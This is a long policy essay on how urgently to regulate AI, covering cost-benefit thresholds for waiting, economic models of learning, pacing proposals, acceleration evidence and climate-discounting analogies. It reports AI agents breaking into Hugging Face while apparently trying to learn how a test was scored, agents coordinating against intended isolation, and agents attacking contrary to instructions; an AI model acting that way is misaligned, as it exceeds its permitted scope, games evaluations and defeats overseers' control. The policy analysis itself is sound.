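- C is the cost of the rule during the year.
- K is the lasting cost if the rule proves needless but stays in force anyway. If q is the chance that the rule proves necessary, the expected lasting cost is (1 − q)K.

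If the government waits, there is a chance h of an irreversible harm during the year that the rule would have prevented. The size of that harm is L. Waiting is better when:

C + (1 − q)K > hL

Suppose C and K are 0.2% and 1% of a year's output, q is 30%, and L is ten years' output. The left side is 0.2% + (0.7 × 1%), or 0.9% of a year's output. L is 1,000% of a year's output, so the two sides are equal when h is 0.9 divided by 1,000, or 0.09%. The government should act now if the chance of a preventable disaster during the year is above about 1 in 1,100.

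That threshold falls within the range of expert opinion. Under rapid progress, LEAP's median forecast implies a yearly risk of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. A rule that prevented half of that risk would make h 0.1%, just enough to justify acting, but if it prevented only a quarter, h would be 0.05% and waiting would be better. The panel's forecast for slow progress implies a risk of less than 0.03% a year, so waiting would be better even if the rule removed all of it. A larger L would favor action in every case, and the loss from the death of a tenth of humanity could easily exceed ten years' output.

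Most of the cost of acting early in this example comes from the chance that a bad rule stays in force. If the rule expired automatically after a year, K would be zero and the break-even risk would fall from 0.09% to 0.02%. An expiry date therefore partly addresses the fear of entrenched rules, though legislators can renew a bad law. Disclosure rules cost even less. If C is 0.001% of a year's output and K is 0.01%, the break-even risk is about 1 in 125,000.

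The calculation overstates the benefit of waiting by assuming that a year will settle the question. If it does so only half the time, and the government otherwise adopts the rule anyway, waiting avoids only half of the expected lasting cost, and the break-even risk drops to 0.055%. A government that keeps postponing its decision runs the risk again every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject most of these inputs. Besides doubting the probabilities, they argue that nobody can reliably estimate a policy's consequences, or even always tell whether it would raise or lower the risk. If nonproliferation made a catastrophe more likely, as they think it might, h would be negative and no value of L could justify the policy. The size of L also depends on moral views, such as how much weight to give people who do not yet exist. This is a good reason not to base the decision on the formula, but the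 formula still helps show where people disagree. Two people who both favor waiting may disagree about whether the danger is small, whether the rule would work, or whether anyone would repeal it.

### How economists model learning

Economic theorists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Their answers differ largely because they assume different things about how people learn whether it is harmful.

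Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn over time whether a new technology is harmful. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may have harmful uses, which a "disaster" would reveal. The disaster does more damage if the technology is more capable, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back.

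Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If people initially put a 30% probability on the technology being dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% per year, that probability falls to about 14% after ten years without one. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that leaves it unable to switch back. In the model, that expected loss is the product of the current probability that the technology is dangerous, the yearly disaster rate, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the loss. If that chance is 50%, the expected loss starts at 1.5% of the full loss per year and falls to about 0.7% after the ten years.

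In this model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually. Under relatively weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster. Private companies adopt the technology too fast if they do not bear all the damage they cause. A tax suited to each sector could correct this. Where such taxes are impractical, the government can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

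In the model, faster growth in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly when the possible damage is large. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse. It also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. This contradicts the claim that AI's promise is too great to justify any delay. But the model measures the value of output to a household that lives forever, so it leaves out the people who would die waiting for a cure.

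Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In his two-period model, society chooses how much AI to adopt in the first period and can respond to what it has seen in the second.

Suppose a technology has a 25% chance of being harmful, and the damage would then be four times the benefit. Expected gains and losses cancel out, so without learning there is no reason to adopt it or to avoid it. In Gans' model, if society can undo adoption, the best choice is to adopt fully at once, because that is certain to reveal any harm and people can then stop. If the periods before and after learning count equally, full adoption remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 40%. If adoption is permanent, the best choice in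 the 25% case is to adopt half at first, because learning still has value but people have to live with whatever they have already adopted.

Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His result applies to catastrophic risk only if smaller, survivable failures come first, because learning that a technology is deadly helps little once the catastrophe has happened.

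*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot later scale down. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator because it escapes part of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator, who does not know what the company has learned or exactly how it weighs risks.

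They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the technology may scale in each period and uses new information to set the next cap. The company can go slower. If a company that likes risk more than society does chooses to hold back, society benefits too, so the regulator loses nothing by allowing this. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway.

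The proof does not determine how tight the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that a 2023 open letter was premature in calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They write that stronger systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. Their June 2026 paper predates *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which described AI agents launching cyberattacks contrary to their instructions. The model behind the proof also has one developer and one regulator, so it leaves out the possibility that a foreign rival ignores the limit.

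### Delaying rules or delaying deployment

"Wait and learn" can mean two nearly opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want lawmakers to hold off on strict limits while companies keep releasing models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society holds back the technology while it learns about the danger. Companies would not slow down enough on their own, so this kind of waiting may require strict rules from the start.

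Whether to gather evidence before or after release depends on the harm. A customer service system that gives bad advice will produce complaints within days, and its owner can switch it off. Delaying a rule does little harm in that case, and a lab trial might miss problems that real customers would find. The case for gathering evidence before release is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a contagious pathogen, because the harm from a single success could be irreversible.

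Releasing today's models also provides less evidence about future ones. Millions of people could use a chatbot safely for a year without anyone learning whether its successor would resist correction. A government could allow wide use of existing models while limiting how quickly developers build more capable ones.

If lawmakers wait to regulate while the facts are uncertain, the public is exposed to any dangers the models have. Delaying the models' release instead costs developers revenue and leaves their customers without products that may have been safe.

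## The case for treating AI governance as urgent

People who want to act now often agree that early rules will be clumsy and that more evidence would improve them, but they disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how much time there is. They argue that the best responses may no longer be available by the time the evidence is conclusive. They give five main reasons, some much stronger than others.

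### AI improves faster than legislatures act

Amodei pointed out in June 2026 that AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. By comparison, Congress can take several years to pass one law. Amodei expected that if the trend continued for another year or two, it would probably produce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of AI systems that outperform the best human experts and work together.

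Europe's AI Act shows how long regulation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. But a faster legislature would have passed a law that missed the most important systems, so the example also gives some support to waiting.

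Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own safety policy. Amodei wrote that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes would be harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy, because Congress seldom revisits laws. This is a good argument for soon passing a law that lets an agency set and revise the tests, rather than one that specifies the tests itself.

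### Some harms are irreversible

A government that responds late to job losses can still compensate the people affected, but it has no such remedy after a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyberattacks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

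Some irreversible steps come well before any harm. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a developer publishes them or a spy steals them. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, a government can no longer keep the model away from people who want to misuse it.

This reason for treating dangers strictly before the evidence is in applies more to biological weapons and loss of control than to cyberattacks, because society can recover from most cyberattacks, even very expensive ones.

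### Institutions take years to build

Before a government can block a dangerous model, it needs tests that detect the danger, thresholds for what counts as too dangerous, and examiners whom both the public and the companies trust. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. OpenAI had worked out how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how anyone would measure risks, define thresholds or set up assessment bodies. The institute concluded that most of what the system needed to work did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

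METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the skills that matter for AI research. Its staff reported in November that these skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The same concern led 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, so ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling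 for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their request.

This is probably the strongest of the five reasons, because it holds even for someone who thinks the danger is remote. A government can put off deciding whether to block models, but if it also puts off hiring and training examiners, it will have no good way to act on its decision. Preparing costs little compared with slowing development.

### Control gets harder once AI speeds up AI research

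AI researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment and interpret the results. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of this work and does it instantly. The remaining work takes a fraction 1 − *s* of the original time, so research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments need computing power and AI would take some time to do its share. But the formula shows why a long period of modest gains could abruptly give way to large ones as AI takes over the last steps.

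Faster AI research would leave less time for everything else, including safety testing. If research doubled in speed, six months' worth of progress at the old pace would happen during a three-month safety test. Researchers would also understand less of what they were building. If an AI system with hidden aims helped to train its successor, it could pass those aims on.

Safety research would accelerate too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Whether safety research would keep up with capabilities research depends on which is easier to automate. An AI system can check in minutes whether a change made a model better at coding, but there is no equally quick test of whether the model will behave well once it has real power. OpenAI also said that its reasons for automating research did not make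 rapid self-improvement desirable.

### Dependence on AI grows

The more money people make from AI, the more of them will oppose limits on it. Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz. The political scientist Dave Karpf noted in September that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential $30 trillion market (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). If it goes public, a slowdown would cost its shareholders money, and many of them would be ordinary savers.

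Political support for action can also grow. By June, Amodei thought a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to it. Governments have also regulated products that people already depended on. The United States began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, when most households owned a car. Dependence makes a pause much harder to impose, but it is a weaker reason to hurry with testing rules, because they leave the product on sale.

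### Binding tests, pacing or a pause

Supporters of urgent action have proposed three quite different remedies.

In June, Amodei proposed binding tests, backed by a government power to block releases. A government agency could run the tests itself or license private organizations to do so. The government could also block models already on sale, but its blocking power would cover only the four dangers tested and would come with protections against political favoritism. Companies would also have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. Developers whose models kept passing could improve them as fast as they liked.

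In September he decided that this was not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July had shown what a large group of misbehaving systems might do. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
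- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of this would need government support to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman, in backing the plan, promised to admit evaluators on similar terms, as Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, recorded.

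Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so a delay would be more useful now. This answers a common complaint that people who ask for more time never say what it is for.

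In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline included risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait.

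The AI Futures Project wants to go further. This research group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the group thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the group thinks American developers should resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing, while the US government looks for ways to slow China down.

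### Where Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree

Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down and would let the government block dangerous models. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. By November he was writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to give a superintelligent system the right aims, even with AI doing much of the research.

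Their disagreement about China follows from this. A leading country can slow down by about the length of its lead before its rival catches up. If making AI safe takes less time than that, the United States can act alone or with its allies. If it takes many years, the US lead is far too short, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also supports talks with China, but Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei does not say so explicitly.

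Narayanan and Kapoor say freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so even a year or two is a long time by comparison. Several of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Amodei's plan therefore depends on tight chip export controls to hold China back while American companies slow down. If chips get past the controls, he faces the same problem as Lifland.

The Toda Peace Institute has a different objection to relying on democracies. It criticized Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democratic states, arguing that a biological weapon or a loss of control over AI would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. That is a good reason to want China in any agreement, but it does not show that action by democracies is useless. As long as American companies build the most capable systems, rules for those companies cover the most dangerous systems.

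Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism about safety more than he argues for it. Lifland's "many years" has no firm basis either, since nobody has solved a comparable problem and recorded how long it took.

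Slowing AI development for too long would do different harm from slowing it too briefly. If a year or two would have been enough, a longer slowdown delays cures and growth, which matters to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If many years are needed, a short slowdown ends with the safety problem unsolved and much more capable systems in use. A unilateral pause is also risky, because each month of it shortens the lead over China by a month if China does not slow down too.

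They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland expects endless disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough, because risk assessment is still crude. A cap avoids most of these disputes, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

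The group's computer model suggests that Amodei's waiting period would gain only a few months. A 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement in AI models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout. Delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage of a model's training, by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue. These estimates are medians with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the November proposals fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September, unless the agency makes the waiting period much longer.

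### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The urgent case rests heavily on the claim that AI research has started to accelerate. Much of the evidence comes from the developers.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave figures for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

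AI agents completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI said people remained central to the work.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but by the formula above, completing 46% of equally long tasks instantly would make the work at most 1.85 times as fast, not counting the time needed to check the results. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the increase overstates the agents' progress if researchers have learned to pick suitable tasks and understates it if they now assign harder ones. OpenAI itself cautioned in September that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in such figures.

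The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

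Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how fragile METR's central estimate is. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

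Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Still, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. It defines this as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds,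 a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

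Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the lab, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any AI help with building models. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

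The companies' accounts conflict less than they appear to. Google DeepMind could write most of its code with AI and still see little acceleration if ideas, computing power or checking were holding it back. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with Anthropic speeding up more than its rivals. The evidence makes some acceleration likely at one or two leading companies, but it does not yet establish a runaway process anywhere.

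### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack the platform, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

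Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, such a group could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this, so it is best read as an informed fear.

The break-in is better evidence about control than about speed. Agents coordinated in a way that their developer had neither intended nor prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the paperclip robot does not cover this case, because the robot's owners could see what a single robot was doing. But the failure was visible and survivable, and it led several companies to promise changes, which is how people who favor waiting expect society to learn. Whether the next failure will be as mild depends partly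 on how much more capable the agents are by then.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

On November 10 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

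The group's earlier forecasts were wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. For example, the group had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the group's prediction.

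Progress then picked up. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and acknowledged that its original method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what length of task AI would have to complete before it could replace engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

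METR's report changed the forecast more than anything else. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasting group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group has not settled why the model failed. Its methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

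The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one company's data, most of which the public cannot see. Planning around 2027 as a firm date would be unwise. But even if the latest of those estimates is two years too early, the milestone would arrive in mid-2030. If legislators started today on a law that took as long as Europe's rules for general-purpose models, it would come into force after that.

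### Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

Critics suspect frontier developers of warning about AI for their own benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Sacks later called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

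Karpf makes the charge in more detail, arguing that Anthropic is winning the race and that its proposals would require competitors to adopt practices it already follows. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that it was not strong enough to make Amodei delay the sale of shares. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If the industry pays them well, they will depend on it, and if they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects AI evaluators without government power behind them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

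Some details of Amodei's plan do not fit the charge. According to Mowshowitz, he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he rejects immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company mainly trying to shelter itself would probably ask for one national standard and that immunity. OpenAI's framework, which carefully specifies how it would preempt state laws, is more open to the accusation. A waiting period would also restrict the leading company most, though a general slowdown could help it keep its lead.

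Many people who give similar warnings have no frontier model to sell. They include Geoffrey Irving, who worked for the British government, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who wrote with the diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that countries should govern AI as they have governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. The AI Futures Project wants a pause that would hurt Anthropic's business. Their support does not prove the warnings right, but it counts against the idea that fear of AI is only a sales technique.

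A speaker's motive affects how far to trust claims that nobody else can check, but not whether those claims are true. Sacks, a technology investor, has an interest in light regulation, but his arguments still have to be answered on their merits. Where speakers have a track record, it can be used to judge their claims. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months' time mostly arrived in 6 to 18 months (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). This is a good reason to take their forecasts of capabilities seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for their forecasts of catastrophe, which have no comparable record.

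Suspicion of self-interest is most useful in designing the rules. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Anthropic's proposals, but Sacks wants less government involvement and Karpf wants more, with regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission holding AI companies liable more aggressively. To address Karpf's worry about evaluators, a government could employ them itself, pay for them with a levy on all frontier developers, and bar them from joining those companies for some years. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic still decided which evidence the public could see. A law could give that decision to a regulator.

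## What the comparison with climate policy shows

Economists have argued since the early 1990s about how soon to act on climate change, another danger that grows while governments decide what to do. They developed many of the tools that people now use to think about delay. Some of their conclusions apply to AI, but others depend on climate damage unfolding over centuries.

### Nordhaus's policy ramp

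Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a kind of investment that people pay for now and that mostly benefits their descendants. The Yale economist William Nordhaus compared it with other uses of the money and concluded that countries should start with modest cuts and deepen them over the century. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, calls this the "climate-policy ramp". At first, factories, education and research into clean energy earn better returns than deep cuts. Those investments make later generations richer, so later generations can afford to cut more.

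In Nordhaus's model, the best carbon price was about $17 a ton in 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. It would reduce emissions by 6% at the start and by 25% in 2100.

### Stern's case for early action

The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, reached a very different conclusion in 2006. It estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more. It also estimated that holding greenhouse gases at a much safer level would cost about 1% of output a year.

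Nordhaus traced the disagreement to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future gains and losses. Stern gave the welfare of future generations almost as much weight as that of people alive today. When Nordhaus put this assumption into his own model, the 2005 carbon price jumped from $17 to $159 a ton and the ramp flattened out. He thought the assumption led to absurd results because, by his calculation, it would justify spending about $7 trillion, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to prevent a loss of 0.01% of output beginning in 2200.

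Dietz and Stern (2008), in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, replied that it is hard to defend giving people less weight because they are born later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, someone born in 1972 would count twice as much as someone born in 2007. A high rate also encourages each generation to leave the costs to the next.

They also denied that discounting alone explained the result. In the Review's model, unchecked warming cost 10.9% of consumption when future people were given nearly equal weight and the model allowed for a wide range of outcomes, including disasters. Without that allowance for risk, the cost fell to 3.5%. With more conventional weights, it was 1.1% with the allowance for risk and 0.6%, less than the cost of prevention, without it. Stern's conclusion therefore depended on both the weight given to future people and the allowance for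 risk.

### Losses in five years and in a hundred

CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* explains where the rates come from. Both economists discount by 1.3% a year because later generations will probably be richer and an extra dollar will mean less to them. Stern adds 0.1% for the chance that humanity dies out, which makes 1.4%. Nordhaus adds 3% for impatience, which he infers from market interest rates, and gets 4.3%.

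At a discount rate *r*, a loss that is *t* years away keeps 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its value:

| Years until the loss | Value kept at 1.4% | Value kept at 4.3% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 81% | 1.15 |
| 25 | 71% | 35% | 2 |
| 100 | 25% | 1.5% | 17 |

The exact discount rates are open to argument. The Cato Institute gives Nordhaus's baseline rate in 2007 as 5.5%. At that rate, a loss a century away counts for less than 0.5% of its full value, but a loss five years away counts for 77%.

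For harm that AI might do within a few years, the choice of discount rate changes the present value by about a fifth at most. That is far smaller than the disagreement over how likely the harm is. Siding with Nordhaus over Stern on discounting is therefore no reason to dismiss a catastrophe expected in 2031.

The case for relying on growth to fund later protection is also weaker over short periods. At a 4.3% annual return, a government that invests $1.48 today will have $100 in a century to repair damage or compensate the victims. To have $100 in five years, it would have to invest $81 today.

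Discount rates matter again if the catastrophe would end humanity, because the loss then includes the output of every later year. If output grows by 1.3% a year, that loss is worth about 1,000 years of current output at a discount rate of 1.4% (1 divided by 0.1%) and about 33 years at 4.3% (1 divided by 3%). Even the lower figure is more than three times the loss of ten years' output in the earlier example of when waiting pays. Using 33 years in that example would lower the break-even risk from 0.09% a year to less than 0.03%.

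Stern's extra 0.1% is a hazard rate. Adding a larger rate for AI would reduce the value placed on everything in the future, which would seem to favor present benefits. But that reasoning holds only if nobody can reduce the risk, and AI safety measures aim to reduce it.

### A small chance of an extreme loss

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought the argument about discount rates might be secondary. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he drew on 22 scientific studies to make what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

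A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose each doubling of the damage makes an outcome half as likely. A loss of 1 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 has 1/4, and a loss of 4 has 1/8. Each adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as an analyst includes worse and worse cases. If each doubling instead made the outcome a quarter as likely, the total would approach a finite limit and the extreme cases would add little to it.

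Weitzman proved a result of the first kind, the "dismal theorem", for a standard way of measuring welfare. He also gave an example with a limit on the loss, in which people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The example measures welfare as −1 divided by consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, so welfare today is −1. It treats the catastrophe as equivalent to living on a thousandth of today's consumption, which gives −1,000. Expected welfare is then (0.995 × −1) + (0.005 × −1,000), or about −6, the same as from a guaranteed one-sixth of today's consumption.

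In the same example, a catastrophe only as bad as living on a hundredth of today's consumption would justify giving up 33% rather than 83%. The answer depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be, which nobody can observe.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Under them, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how tiny the chance that it would hit. He also looked for the fat tail in the data and did not find it. Ancient ice cores suggested that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and economic disasters in 188 countries since 1950 did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, still found it implausible that unlikely disasters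 would have little influence on the analysis. Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), agreeing that such events need careful attention but finding no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, though he judged climate change the most critical. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to extreme events.

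Nordhaus's reply is harder to make about AI, because there is no record like the ice cores to set an upper limit on what a more capable system could do. His asteroid example also concerns tiny probabilities, while many AI researchers estimate the risk from AI at several percent. But the lack of data weakens Weitzman's argument too. He had 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, whereas the AI estimates rest mostly on judgment. Remedies can also have extreme outcomes. Weitzman raised this problem about geoengineering, and people who put national advantage first raise a similar one when they warn that a slowdown could leave an authoritarian state in control of the most powerful AI.

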